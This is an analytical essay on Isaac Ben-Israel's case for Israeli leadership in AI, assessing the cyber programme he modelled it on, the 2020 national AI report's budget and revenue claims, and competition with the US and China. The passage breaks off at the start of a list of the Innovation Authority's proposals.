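# Isaac Ben-Israel on AI, Great-Power Competition and Israel's Place in It

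## Ben-Israel's background and the cyber programme he took as a model

Isaac Ben-Israel is a retired Israeli major general and a professor at Tel Aviv University. He has led work on two national technology plans, one on cybersecurity in 2011 and one on artificial intelligence, which he led with Eviatar Matania from 2018. He argues that a country's security and economy depend on leadership in AI, and that a small state can stay among the leaders if its government concentrates effort early.

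The fullest statement of this case is a report to Israel's prime minister dated 1 September 2020, by Ben-Israel, Matania and Leehe Friedman. It came out of the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems. They use "intelligent systems" to mean AI together with related technologies such as robotics, sensors and quantum computing. Much of their confidence comes from the earlier cyber plan, which they regard as a success worth repeating.

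Ben-Israel worked in military research before he took on both plans. His Tel Aviv University profile, *Prof. Isaac Ben-Israel*, lists posts in air force operations, intelligence and weapon development, followed by head of military research and development from 1991 to 1997. In January 1998 he took over the Defence Ministry's directorate for weapons and technological infrastructure (MAFAT, by its Hebrew acronym), which he ran until he left the army in 2002. He then joined the university, where he founded the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security and has headed the cyber research centre since 2014. He also chaired the Israel Space Agency from 2005 to 2022, and the National Council for Research and Development from 2010 to 2017, according to American Friends of Tel Aviv University, in *TAU's Professor Isaac Ben-Israel to receive Distinguished Service Award*. His post at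 the National Council led to the cyber job.

### Quality over quantity

Ben-Israel starts from the old Israeli idea that, because Israel has far fewer people than its enemies, it needs better people and better technology. *Israeli Defense in the Age of Cyber War* (2017), an article in Middle East Quarterly, traces this idea to the early days of the state, when Israel sought a "qualitative edge" over Arab adversaries with larger populations and more resources.

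Ben-Israel noticed early that a country that relies on technology for its strength can also be hurt through it. He told The Jerusalem Post in July 2021 that he drafted a letter about this while he was running MAFAT, during Ehud Barak's time as prime minister. He reasoned that Israel had an advantage in cyber only as long as nobody else understood what cyber could do. Once others did, the advantage would become a disadvantage, because computers control everything in Israel. The BESA Center (2024), an Israeli research institute, similarly argues that Israel is more vulnerable than its adversaries because it depends on networks far more than they do. A lead in technology therefore needs constant renewal.

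The answer in the 2020 report is a feedback loop that runs from university research to industry, from industry to defence, and from defence back to the universities. Ben-Israel's cyber team had described most of its links nine years earlier, in the plan that Israel's Ministry of Science and Technology published as *המיזם הקיברנטי הלאומי* (2011), "The National Cyber Initiative". In the cyber case it works like this:

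1. Universities do the basic research and train the graduates.
2. Companies hire those graduates and turn the research into products. The larger the industry, the more the country gets back from its universities, since knowledge and people have more places to go.
3. The defence establishment draws on the companies for skilled people and for quick, cheap development. For a country that is already among the leaders, building at home costs less than buying abroad.
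4. Defence gives back. It trains people who later work in industry, pays for applied research, and acts as the first customer for untested products. New threats then create demand for new abilities, and the universities and companies go to work again.

The 2011 team argued that when the civilian and military sides share the cost of training, research and equipment, each gets more than it could afford alone. Once defence spending has paid for this base, they argued, using it to drive economic growth costs very little extra.

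This is a plausible account of how a lead sustains itself, but it explains much less about how a country gets one. The links can also break, most obviously through secrecy. In an August 2018 Globes interview, *We'll make Israel one of world's AI leaders*, Ben-Israel recalled that the Finance Ministry had wanted to pay for cyber out of the defence budget first and let civilians benefit later. He objected that work done for security stays classified and gets out "only after 20 years". The 2011 team accordingly asked the army and military intelligence to change their policy on publishing academic work.

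The other constraint is the supply of skilled workers. The team's economics sub-committee pointed out that unemployment among skilled computing workers was close to zero, so new cyber jobs would mostly draw people from other technology firms and could push up wages there. The country gains only the difference between what those people produce in cyber and what they would have produced in their previous jobs.

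### The cyber programme, 2010–2012

In 2010 the public learned of Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and governments everywhere began paying attention to cyber. *Israel Defense Forces and National Cyber Defense* recounts that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked Ben-Israel, then chairman of the National Council for Research and Development, to review the field and recommend a policy.

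Netanyahu formally appointed the team on 17 November 2010. More than 80 people worked on the review for about half a year, in eight sub-committees. The committee above them included the commander of Unit 8200 (the army's signals intelligence unit), senior Finance Ministry officials and the head of the body that funds Israel's universities. Ben-Israel sent Netanyahu the result on 5 May 2011. Its goal was to put Israel among the world's top five countries in cyber by 2015.

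The team found the main gap in civilian defence. Existing agencies protected the military and critical infrastructure such as electricity, but no national body had authority over the rest of the civilian sector. The team recommended a national cyber headquarters, a body to secure civilian networks, a supercomputing centre, more university research, and cyber education starting well before university. Ben-Israel wanted a budget of NIS 100 million for the headquarters, according to Globes' *Israel vulnerable to cyber attack on civilian targets* (2011).

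The government quickly set up a National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office through Resolution 3611 of 7 August 2011. The resolution, titled *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (Government of Israel, 2011) in an unofficial English translation, gave the Bureau's head 90 days from his appointment to submit a work plan based on principles that Ben-Israel had laid out. His report therefore influenced government policy unusually directly. The Bureau's powers were modest, though. It was mainly an advisory and coordinating body, the resolution did not apply to the army, the police or the intelligence services, and the Bureau's budget for the rest of 2011 could not exceed NIS 4.5 million.

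The Bureau opened on 1 January 2012, and Matania became its head. Three years later, after a second task force under Ben-Israel, the government created a separate National Cyber Authority responsible for defence. In 2018 it merged the two into the National Cyber Directorate.

Ben-Israel remembers the programme's approval and implementation as remarkably smooth. He told Globes that ministers settled most of the 13 sections submitted to the government in their first discussion, and only the budget needed more time. Implementation ran ahead of the plan. He joked to Netanyahu that they hadn't really needed the government decision, because the agencies already understood what they had to do.

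### What the figures show

In the 2020 report, the authors credit Israel with about 5–10% of global cyber exports and close to 20% of global business investment in cyber research and development. In November 2019, Globes' *Israel's national AI plan unveiled* put the cost of the entire programme at NIS 2.5 billion, or roughly $700 million at the time, without a breakdown by year or ministry.

Most of the export figures come from the Bureau and its successor, the agencies whose work they were measuring. Israel National News reported that Matania told the cabinet exports in 2013 were about $3 billion, or 5% of the world market. The Bureau announced $6 billion and 10% for 2014. Ben-Israel acknowledged to C4ISRNET (2015) that the total included only what companies chose to report, so actual exports might be higher, and that some firms might also be reporting the same sales to the Defence Ministry.

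The Israel Export Institute put 2014 exports at $3 billion, half the Bureau's total, according to Globes' *Israeli cyber sector exports soar to $3 billion in 2014* (2015). One of the institute's officials added that cyber is far harder to track than traditional industries. In its *Israeli cyber industry report*, the Israel National Cyber Directorate estimated exports of $5.5–6 billion for 2017, which means that exports nearly doubled in three years if the Export Institute was right about 2014, but did not grow at all if the Bureau was. A real doubling between 2013 and 2014 is hard to believe when, by Ben-Israel's own account, the number of companies had grown by 25%. A broader count seems likelier. The Directorate's 2017 estimate, for example, includes the Israeli research centres of foreign companies.

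The investment figure has firmer support, but its label is too broad. Start-Up Nation Central, a non-profit that keeps a database of Israeli technology companies, found that Israeli firms received a fifth of the world's venture capital investment in cybersecurity in 2018, as Baumer (2019) reported in *Israeli Companies Bagged a Fifth of All Cyber Venture Capital Investments*. The "close to 20%" figure very probably comes from this finding or a closely related one. Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies. It excludes what large established firms spend on their own research, so a fifth of venture capital is much less than a fifth of all business research.

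Ben-Israel has also given different figures for Israel's share of the money raised worldwide in 2019. He put it at "close to 30%" in a February 2021 Forbes article, *Artificial Intelligence is the Key to Economic Recovery*, which I-AML reprinted, and at 26% in his interview with The Jerusalem Post a few months later. The upward trend is still clear enough. Matania had put the share at 11% in 2013, and the Directorate put it at 31% in 2020, in a news report that BigID, a data-security company, reposted.

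The industry did very well, but some of the best evidence for doubting that the programme was the cause comes from Ben-Israel's own side. The 2011 team counted about 150 information-security companies already operating in Israel in 2009. Its economics sub-committee judged the industry to be among the world's leaders, saw no shortage of private capital, and expected cyber firms to win a growing share of state research support even without targeted help. Ben-Israel said in 2018 that the high-tech ecosystem of companies, universities and public bodies had existed for 30 years. "We just took it and tilted it a little" towards cyber, he told Globes.

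Some of the industry's founders give the government even less credit. Nir Zuk rose through the Israeli security company Check Point and later became its strongest competitor. In *The Cybersecurity Industry Snowball Effect*, a chapter of the book *The Battle for Your Computer*, he says Check Point set off a chain reaction in which good companies produce good people, who start new companies. In another chapter, *Free Hand or Bear Hug*, Check Point's longtime chief executive, Gil Shwed, says the state's job is first of all "not to get in the way".

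Entrepreneurs often say this, and it's only half convincing here. The economics sub-committee that expected growth without special help also insisted that the existing industry was the product of heavy government activity, including years of research subsidies, university funding and military training. Zuk grants that Unit 8200 and similar units supply the engineers. The state plausibly did a great deal to build Israeli cybersecurity, but most of that happened before 2011, so it is weak evidence of what the NIS 2.5 billion achieved.

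The 2017 sales figures support the same conclusion. The Israel National Cyber Directorate estimated that publicly traded companies had revenue of close to $3 billion, while start-ups brought in only $500–600 million. One would expect a new programme's effects to appear first in start-ups, which still accounted for a small share of sales.

Matania makes the best argument on the other side. In JNS's *How Israel became the world's cyber powerhouse*, he says that Israel usually leads only in relative terms, such as academic publications per head, whereas in cyber it is a power in absolute numbers. Other Israeli technology fields draw on the same universities and investors but have not reached that position, so something about cyber must be different. It could be the programme, or it could be that cyber is the civilian field closest to what Unit 8200 trains people to do, which was true long before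 2011. Nobody has produced a comparison that would distinguish between these explanations.

The programme most likely helped by supporting work that private investors had no reason to pay for. Ben-Israel recalls that Israel had no open academic research on cybersecurity before the plan, because the subject was secret. Universities now have cyber research centres, and high schools teach cybersecurity. This probably helped the industry grow, but it doesn't justify crediting the programme with all of Israel's share of the world market.

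### The commission of 2018

Netanyahu turned to the same two men for AI. The 2020 report dates the start of the National Initiative to a meeting in February 2018 and its mandate to May. Work began in June. The target, closely copied from the cyber programme's, was for Israel to be among the world's top five countries in AI within five years.

The AI effort also followed the cyber programme's method. Ben-Israel and Matania led a steering committee that included the heads of the bodies responsible for industrial, military and academic research. Under it, volunteers worked in sub-teams on particular subjects. In August 2018 Ben-Israel was planning for about 80 specialists, the size of the cyber effort, but some 300 people eventually took part. They worked in 14 sub-teams according to the 2020 report, though the press had counted 15. Part I of the report contains the strategy by Ben-Israel, Matania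 and Friedman. Part II contains the sub-teams' own reports, so a proposal there is not necessarily one that Ben-Israel argued for himself.

Industry was keen to join. During the August 2018 interview, the manager of a multinational's development centre called to offer to head one of the committees. Globes asked whether including a company like Intel created a conflict of interest. Ben-Israel answered that such companies might not be full members and would attend only some of the discussions, and that he and his colleagues were working out these details "on the fly".

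## Why he says AI decides national power, and how he describes the race

Ben-Israel thinks AI matters more than cyber did because it reaches into more of life. In the 2021 Forbes article that I-AML reprinted, he listed medicine, transport, retail and customer service alongside security. He added that anyone who wants to master AI has to understand law, business and even philosophy as well as mathematics. In the 2020 report, he, Matania and Friedman turned this into a case for national leadership. It goes roughly like this:

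1. Computing has passed through three stages: the computer, then cyber, and now intelligent systems.
2. AI is "an infrastructure of infrastructures", meaning that other technologies will come to depend on it, much as they depend on electricity.
3. So a country has to lead in AI if it wants to lead in the technologies that come later.
4. Israel's security and economy rest on its lead in technology.
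5. Therefore Israel must lead in AI.

Ben-Israel gives a slightly different version of the three stages in the Forbes article, where information technology made high tech the main engine of Israel's growth from the late 1980s, the cyber plan began a second revolution in 2011, and AI is the third. You can reject both versions and still think that everything will soon depend on AI.

In a 2026 podcast with The Jerusalem Post, he gave a military example of that dependence: the search for Iranian ballistic missile launchers, which can fire from anywhere in a very large country. He said thousands of analysts would need thousands of years to search the satellite images metre by metre, while a trained model recognises a launcher in a fraction of a second. He credits AI with the five-minute alerts that Israelis received before the sirens.

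Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman (2020) also argue that AI could improve public services in *Harnessing Innovation*, written for the Council of Europe's committee on AI. They wrote it in a personal capacity, a month after the date on the report to the prime minister. Israel's population grows by 1.9% a year, almost four times the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and over 40% of Israelis live on less than 7% of the land. Hospitals and roads are overloaded, and the three hope AI can get more out of them at lower cost.

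All this makes a good case that Israel needs AI, but a weaker one that it needs to lead in AI. Every country needs electricity, but plenty do well with imported turbines. If AI is like electricity, a country needs only a reliable supply.

There are two ways to fill the gap. The first is to say that foreign suppliers might refuse to sell, which looks more plausible than it did in 2020. In *WAICO והמאבק על עיצוב הסדר העולמי של הבינה המלאכותית* ("WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the World AI Order"), an analysis for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Vaknin (2026) observes that governments increasingly treat access to advanced models as a strategic resource, subject to export policy and national security.

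The other argument is that a military edge is relative. If Israel's enemies can buy the same AI that Israel buys, it gives Israel no advantage, so Israel needs something they can't get. This is the old idea of a qualitative edge, but the argument holds only for defence. An Israeli hospital gets the full benefit of its software even if every hospital in Denmark has the same program.

### A race of many countries

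The 2020 report describes a race with many competitors. More than 30 countries had published national AI strategies or plans since 2017, and the report quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever rules this sphere "will be the ruler of the world". The remark is good evidence of how some leaders talked about AI, but it doesn't show that they were right. Russia's own spending hardly matched Putin's rhetoric, since Ben-Israel's Forbes article put Russian government investment at about $3.4 billion, against tens of billions for China.

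China comes first in government spending in the 2020 report, and its declared goal is to lead the world in AI by 2030. For the United States, the authors cite budget language about great-power competition, Washington's usual term for its rivalry with China and Russia. Ben-Israel also mentions the executive order with which Donald Trump launched an American AI initiative in early 2019. The Europeans were spending less: €1.5 billion over five years in France, €3 billion by 2025 in Germany, and another €1.5 billion from the EU's research programme. (The Forbes article has the French and German sums in dollars.)

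It's hard to rank anyone from these figures because they cover different periods and mix spending with promises. They also leave out companies, which is a serious omission. Ben-Israel told Globes in 2018 that only firms like Facebook, Intel, IBM and Alibaba could invest "on the level of a country" to create core AI technologies. He concluded that the Israeli state had to build the basic infrastructure, since no Israeli company was big enough.

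In the same interview, though, he said that since the industrial revolution the big money has always come from governments, with markets following later. He gave the aeroplane, the computer, GPS and the mobile phone as examples. GPS fits this pattern, but the aeroplane doesn't, because the Wright brothers funded theirs from their bicycle business and the US Army became a customer afterwards. AI also fits poorly, since governments paid for much of the early research but private companies paid for the large models that now lead the field. Comparing government budgets would therefore have been a poor way to predict who would win the AI race.

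Counting companies also produces odd results. In the Council of Europe paper, Ben-Israel and colleagues cite the investment firm Asgard, which ranked Israel third in the world with 11% of the market for "AI solutions", level with China. The underlying study seems to have counted start-ups. Israel, with 8.5 million people, can tie with China on that measure because a start-up with ten employees counts the same as one with thousands.

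Ben-Israel knows that a country's standing in a technology is hard to measure. When The Jerusalem Post asked him about cyber power in 2021, he said you could count jobs, patents, publications or demonstrated capabilities. The same article cites an index that put the US alone at the top in cyber and Israel in the next tier, with China, Russia and Britain. A target like "top five in AI" is hard to measure for the same reason, since a country can rank third on one list and be missing from another.

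Ben-Israel seems to have said very little about the contest between the US and China as such. China comes up twice in the 2026 podcast with The Jerusalem Post, neither time in connection with AI. One mention is of a Chinese satellite that sends messages to the ground using quantum communication. The other is of a thriller in which a cyber conflict between China and Taiwan spirals towards world war. Ben-Israel says he persuaded Netanyahu to read the novel on a flight to London and that, after returning, Netanyahu put him in charge of the cyber initiative. When Ben-Israel discusses AI, he mentions other countries mainly as a reason for Israel to hurry.

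By late 2026 the competition looks much more like a contest between the US and China. The US tries to keep its lead by controlling advanced chips, the machines that make them and the best models, as Vaknin describes, and it draws its allies into a technology partnership called Pax Silica. China offers poorer countries training, infrastructure and cheap models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 29 founding members and promised to train 5,000 specialists from developing countries within five years. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *AI Strategy 2026* (2026), the US will continue to lead in large models and China will lead in industrial deployment. Ben-Israel's crowded field was a fair description of who had published a strategy, but it gave little idea of how far these two countries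 would pull ahead of the rest.

### Inventing AI and using it

Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI and founded the ChinAI newsletter, has a general objection to the argument that leading in AI brings national power, though he doesn't aim it at Ben-Israel. In the McKinsey Global Institute interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he talked about "unsexy AI" and questioned the popular idea that data is like oil. He makes the full argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

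Ding argues that when a technology is useful almost everywhere, the country that spreads it through its whole economy gains more than the country that invents it first. The industry that makes electrical equipment, for example, is only a small part of any economy. Most of the gain comes over decades, as factories, shops and offices learn to work differently. So a country most needs a very large number of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary jobs. His examples include the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the new chemical industry but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and mass-production methods across many industries.

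If Ding is right, an "infrastructure of infrastructures" is the sort of technology where being first matters least. Some of Ben-Israel's own evidence points that way. In the Forbes article he valued the global AI market at $1.9 trillion in 2019, citing Gartner and McKinsey. Gartner's figure estimates what businesses gain from using AI, including cost savings, so it mostly measures adoption. Even the launcher example is partly about adoption. Software that recognises objects in pictures is not secret, and Israel also needed the satellite images and people who could build the software into a warning system that worked in time.

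Ding's objection has limits here because he is explaining how great powers overtake each other economically over several decades. A small country that depends on technology exports has to make something others want to buy, and an army may need its advantage next month. His objection therefore weakens the economic half of Ben-Israel's argument more than the military half.

The 2020 report also contains a partial reply. It too compares AI with electricity, and it calls for data literacy for everyone, which is close to what Ding would recommend. In 2018 Ben-Israel told Globes that he wanted every student in every faculty to take a basic course in machine learning, so that even researchers in literature or architecture could analyse their data. He thought high schools might make the subject compulsory. In the Council of Europe paper, Ben-Israel and colleagues describe Israel's approach as combining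 wide and fair use of AI with a leading industry to develop it. They think each helps the other, because use improves services and the economy, which creates demand for new products.

That answer is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim. If use drives the loop, a country could do well by excelling at using AI that others invented. The loop also needs a government that can use AI, and the three report in the same paper that Israeli ministries varied a lot in digital maturity. As of 2020, the government was still finishing its policy on balancing the need for data against legal and ethical limits. Fairly modest AI already helped where the data existed. Israel's disease-control centre, for example, was using an algorithm to check cancer diagnoses on more than 100,000 forms a year.

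Adoption also matters between countries. Vaknin argues that China can gain influence without leading every performance test. If its models are good, cheap and open, foreign governments and companies will build on them, and the more they build, the harder it will be for them to switch. Ding's mechanism works inside a country's own economy, but both mechanisms let a country in second place gain power.

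Talk of controlling AI is still popular in Israel. In November 2026, i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026) quoted the country's top AI official as saying that whoever controls AI "will control the switch of states". The occasion was the launch of an institute to work on nine national challenges that are mostly about adopting AI, including the health system, education and an ageing population.

### What the race does to his view of risk

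If national security depends on leading in AI, then any rule that slows AI down weakens that security. But Ben-Israel and his co-authors also warn in the 2020 report that people lose some control over algorithms that alter themselves. The ethics sub-team, under Karin Nahon, said part of the problem is that the systems are so complex that it is difficult to predict their behaviour or check it in advance, and that people wrongly treat the output as scientific truth. Nahon's team also wrote questions for developers, including how much damage would follow if someone misused the product or lost control of it.

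But the danger that gave the National Initiative its name is attack. In the Council of Europe paper, Ben-Israel and colleagues explain that the word "secured" reflects their view of security as the layer on which everything else in AI rests. AI makes a country rely even more on computers, and so gives attackers more ways in. The cyber sub-team identified two kinds of threat:

- Attackers can tamper with an AI system so that it makes false or biased decisions, or steal the intellectual property inside it.
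- They can use AI as a weapon, to launch more sophisticated cyberattacks.

The sub-team left open whether and how anyone can certify an AI system as secure and reliable. This extends Ben-Israel's old fear about cyber to AI. He also saw a commercial side, since he expected Israeli systems to resist break-ins better than foreign ones.

The three also treat security as a human rights issue. Privacy means little if hackers can steal the data, and a carefully designed system can still discriminate if somebody has corrupted its training data. They say that global discussions of human rights often overlook the right to life and security, without which people can't enjoy their other rights. The point is fair, but it's also convenient for the three, who want ethics and national strength to support each other.

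They want only as much regulation as is needed to maintain adequate ethical standards, because over-regulation can stifle innovation, especially in new technologies, and they regard innovation as fundamental to Israel's economy and security. Nahon's team provided the details, matching the type of regulation to the level of risk. High-risk uses get legislation and self-regulation before any harm occurs. For low-risk uses, professional standards and self-regulation can be enough. For uses in between, courts have more room to develop the law case by case.

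This is sensible, but it leaves a gap. The team also recommended non-legal regulation for high-risk situations in which the technology moves too fast for legislation. In the same table, they admitted that such regulation has no reliable enforcement and favours strong players. AI that is both dangerous and fast-moving could therefore end up under the weakest rules. A race makes this worse, because a company that stops to check its product falls behind one that doesn't.

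The team wanted to prohibit some conduct outright, test products under supervision and have regulators keep reviewing their policies, rather than leave everything to the companies. The first of its 11 guidelines is to align Israel's rules with international ones and help shape them, which is probably the most a small country can do about firms the size of Facebook or Alibaba.

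## How a small state could compete: organisation, chosen fields, computing power and talent

Ben-Israel thinks Israel can catch up in AI partly because it is small. In a 2018 interview with Globes, he admitted that Israel was behind. It had some simple machine-learning applications, but he called these "a misleading façade" because Israelis had yet to take up many other uses of AI. He also accepted that each part of Israel's high-tech world struggles to compete with some centre abroad. But he thought the parts could be organised around one plan because they are close together and "everyone knows everyone else". He thought Americans couldn't do this even if they wanted to, because Silicon Valley and Boston are far apart and the country has 300 million people.

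In the 2020 report, Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman admit that Israel cannot match the superpowers' money or numbers, so it has to make up much of the difference by organising quickly.

This argument has some merit, but the United States is the wrong comparison. Americans have never needed to join Silicon Valley to Boston. Silicon Valley is a small place where investors, engineers and professors know each other, and it has far more money than Israel. In Israel, generals and ministers also belong to the same network, which probably helps most in defence. Other small countries, such as Singapore, can organise quickly too. Ben-Israel keeps books about Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, in his office.

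### Choosing the fields

Ben-Israel told Globes that Israel couldn't focus on more than three or four areas, and he named finance, health, transport, and industry (meaning robotics and connected devices). He wanted each to be a model that would pull the rest of the economy along. In transport, for example, he imagined city-wide planning so good that traffic lights would be unnecessary.

The list had changed by November 2019, when Globes saw parts of the committees' draft. The committees now considered agriculture, which Ben-Israel hadn't mentioned, the most promising field, because Israel already has expertise in farming and research on plant diseases isn't subject to the privacy rules that slow medical research. They also proposed national projects, including shorter waits in the health system, better digital government services, and a trial city, probably Tel Aviv, for autonomous vehicles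 and smart traffic lights.

A limit of three or four fields means little unless somebody turns fields down. That is hard when each of these fields is easy to defend and the process has 300 participants from government, the army, universities and industry.

The best choice on the list is AI that can withstand cyberattacks. Ben-Israel said in 2018 that Israel was already strong in anything connecting AI with cyber, which he didn't say about health or finance. His example was the self-driving car, where a hack could endanger the passengers. Demand for this protection should also grow whoever wins the AI race, so an Israeli company could do well by protecting American or Chinese systems.

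Proving that the product works is difficult. Buyers can't judge whether a car would withstand a skilled attacker as easily as they can judge whether it stays in its lane. The cyber sub-team had left open whether anyone can certify an AI system as secure. Without some trusted test, Israeli firms would have trouble charging extra for security.

### Computing power

The 2020 report also calls for a supercomputer and a cloud (a large pool of computers that users reach over a network) in Israel, on the grounds that emergencies, embargoes or boycotts could cut the country off from foreign machines. The 2019 draft recommended a tender for the cloud, with Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Intel as likely participants. Industry sources told Globes that the computers, without storage and communications, would cost NIS 500 million over five years.

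In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, his administration sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *The Temptation of Chinese AI*, explain that Tier 1 held 18 trusted allies, while Tier 3 included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which could buy none of these chips. Israel was placed in Tier 2, whose members faced limits. They took this as a sign that Washington doubted both Israel's alignment with American strategy and its ability to develop AI responsibly. Israel's Manufacturers Association warned of severe damage to the technology industry, and Netanyahu raised the matter in Washington a few weeks later.

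The Trump administration then cancelled the rule. It had not issued a replacement by April 2026, according to *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy from the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds technology companies. Israel wants the equivalent of Tier 1 in any new rule.

The worry about supply was therefore justified, although the restriction came from Israel's closest ally. The proposed remedy only partly addresses the threat. A data centre in Israel helps if a foreign cloud company cuts off its Israeli customers or a war damages connections abroad. It helps much less if the United States stops selling chips, because it runs on American ones. At most it works as a stockpile, since the installed chips keep running while they slowly go out of date.

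Israel eventually got its national supercomputer. It has about 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and Nebius, a foreign cloud company, operates it. According to EU Reporter, science minister Gila Gamliel called it part of an "independent and innovative infrastructure". Having the computer in Israel is useful, but it's hard to call it independent.

Israel decided to build the machine in 2021, but Sobelman and Genkin found it still at the tender stage in February 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that a small country can organise itself quickly just because its leaders know each other.

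Around the same time, some Israelis hoped they might need fewer chips than they had thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model called R1, which press reports said cost less than $6 million to train. Israel's science ministry suggested that the country could become a global AI leader without massive investments. If that were true, it would strengthen Ben-Israel's argument, because skill could replace money.

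Sobelman and Genkin thought it was mostly wishful thinking. The $6 million covered only the final training run of a different DeepSeek model, V3, and the company hadn't disclosed what R1 cost. Industry estimates put V3's total cost at about $500 million, including data centres, hardware, electricity and staff. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 chips, while the Israeli supercomputer was then supposed to have the equivalent of 1,500. DeepSeek also owned far more chips than it used for that run, perhaps 50,000 of the same generation.

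The finished Israeli machine is much larger than the one they were discussing and, on paper, more powerful than the system that trained V3. But many companies and universities share it through a voucher scheme. It should be very useful for research and smaller models, though it won't make Israel a rival to the companies that build the largest models.

### Talent

In 2018 Ben-Israel proposed a basic university course in machine learning. The 2019 draft also included an AI exam for high-school graduation and a compulsory course in research methods that use AI. The committees wanted four to six university research centres and more research students from abroad. Israel hopes to compete on quality, but it ranked only 18th in the world in AI publications per head in 2017, Globes reported.

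It is harder to find people to teach all this. The big technology companies pay experts salaries that neither universities nor local firms can match. The authors' answer is to let professors work in industry for part of their time and to give researchers up to 80% of the intellectual property they create. (Globes described the draft rather differently, reporting that researchers already held most of the intellectual property and that the committees wanted to change this.)

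Letting professors work in industry is sensible, because a university is better off with half of a good researcher's time than with none of it. But if that time comes from teaching, the plan makes the shortage of graduates worse. The share of intellectual property is a weaker attraction, because most inventions never earn much, while a job at Google provides a regular salary.

The school reforms are also too slow to contribute much to the National Initiative's goal of putting Israel in the top five within five years. A pupil who takes the new AI exam at 18 will usually spend two or three years in the army and then several more at university, so the country would see most of the benefit later.

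By 2026 it was also less clear which skills to teach. The Israel Innovation Authority complains that universities still don't supply enough people with AI training, but it also expects AI programming tools to reduce demand for programmers or change the work programmers do. Ben-Israel's idea of teaching machine learning to literature students may therefore remain useful for longer than the committees' goal of supplying industry with enough engineers.

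### A central administration

The 2020 report recommended an AI administration in the Prime Minister's Office, with about NIS 1 billion a year. In the 2019 draft, the committees had explained why a coordinating body was needed. Responsibility for technology was spread across the Innovation Authority, the communications and science ministries, the Digital Israel programme, the universities' budget committee and several defence agencies, and no one was in charge of all of them.

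The report's sub-team on government disagreed with the proposal for a central administration. Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman answered the objection and kept the recommendation.

The argument about smallness makes a central body harder to justify. If everyone in Israel already knows everyone else, it is unclear why they need a new administration to make them cooperate. The best answer is that knowing people doesn't give you control over their budgets. Half the money for the plan was supposed to come from existing spending, and a ministry is unlikely to give up its share because its director knows Ben-Israel, so someone with the prime minister's backing has to take it.

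On the other hand, if AI is going to be like electricity, every ministry will have to learn to use it, and no central office can do that for them. Ben-Israel told The Jerusalem Post in 2022 that the army, for example, was "running ahead very quickly" with AI for its own needs and wasn't waiting for the government. The army had its own money and knew what it wanted, whereas a hospital or a school system often has neither the money nor a clear idea of what it wants.

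The authors have the better case for things that ministries need to share, such as a supercomputer, and a weaker one for getting each ministry to adopt AI. The cyber programme doesn't settle the question, because its bureau mainly advised and coordinated. Israel also never tried the version the authors wanted. The directorate it finally set up in the Prime Minister's Office started with NIS 120 million and 20 posts, according to The Jerusalem Post.

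### The budget and the promised return

The proposed budget was NIS 10 billion over five years, or NIS 2 billion a year, with half diverted from existing budgets and half new. That is four times the reported cost of the entire cyber programme.

The sum seems to come from a rule of thumb. According to Globes, the draft's premise was that a country needs a large initial investment, equal to 10–20% of government spending on civilian research and development, to overtake those already in the field. The Israeli government spent about NIS 10 billion a year, so the plan needed NIS 1–2 billion, and the final report used the top of that range.

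This gives AI's share of the research budget, but not what the country needs to buy. It also omits the loss to other fields, which would be a tenth of their government funding if the diverted NIS 1 billion came out of civilian research. Perhaps AI deserves the money more, but somebody should have to show that it does.

In return, the authors expected Israel to earn $30–40 billion a year by capturing 5% of the growth in the world AI market. NIS 2 billion was about $600 million at the time, so the expected revenue was at least fifty times the government's yearly investment. It was also at least five times the highest estimate of Israel's cyber exports.

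For 5% of the growth to equal $30–40 billion, the world market has to grow by $600–800 billion. Forecasts at the time included numbers that large, but they often measured something other than sales. McKinsey, for instance, predicted that AI could produce $3.5–5.8 trillion a year in "business value", which, like Gartner's figure, includes the savings of businesses that use AI.

Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 for software that saves it $1 million in staff time. The software's business value is about $1 million, but the company that made it earns only $100,000. If Israel captures 5% of the world's AI sales, it gets 5% of what customers pay for AI, not 5% of the business value.

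If suppliers everywhere earned a tenth of the value they create, as in the hospital example, the $30–40 billion would become $3–4 billion. That would still be a good result for NIS 2 billion a year, and would roughly match the lower estimates of the cyber industry's exports. The authors didn't need the larger figure to make a case for investing, and using it makes their case look less careful than it is.

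Even the smaller figure includes future revenue that would have come without the plan. Investors put $2.25 billion into Israeli AI companies in 2018, before there was a plan. This was 37% of all investment in Israeli technology, although AI companies made up only 17% of Israeli technology firms.

### Why AI is harder than cyber

The most serious objection to copying the cyber programme is that AI needs far more capital, land and electricity. A cybersecurity start-up mainly needs clever people, whom Israel had, but a company building one of the largest AI models also needs tens of thousands of chips, somewhere to put them, and enough power to run and cool them.

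Good organisation can make up for a small disadvantage in money, but not for the current gap between Israel and the largest American technology companies. The Israel Innovation Authority expects the five largest to make capital investments of $660–690 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the whole five-year Israeli plan, about $3 billion, in less than two days.

The objection rules out any hope that Israel could build the leading general models, but it matters much less for the rest of the plan. Ben-Israel himself had said that only the giants could create the core technologies, and using AI for traffic control or crop disease doesn't require a $100 billion data centre. The "top five in AI" target covers both kinds of work, though, so it makes the plan sound more ambitious than its better parts are.

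The Innovation Authority's draft of April 2026 is clearer about this. Its authors write that Israel "does not have, and will not have" an advantage in the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason, plan and act at or beyond human level. They expect any breakthrough to come from Silicon Valley or China. Israel should instead lead where "excellence outweighs scale", and they propose four places to try:

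- **Applications.** Israel didn't invent the internet, but it built leading companies in cybersecurity, finance and business software on top of it. The Authority wants at least ten new AI companies that reach either a $1 billion valuation or $100 million in yearly recurring revenue.
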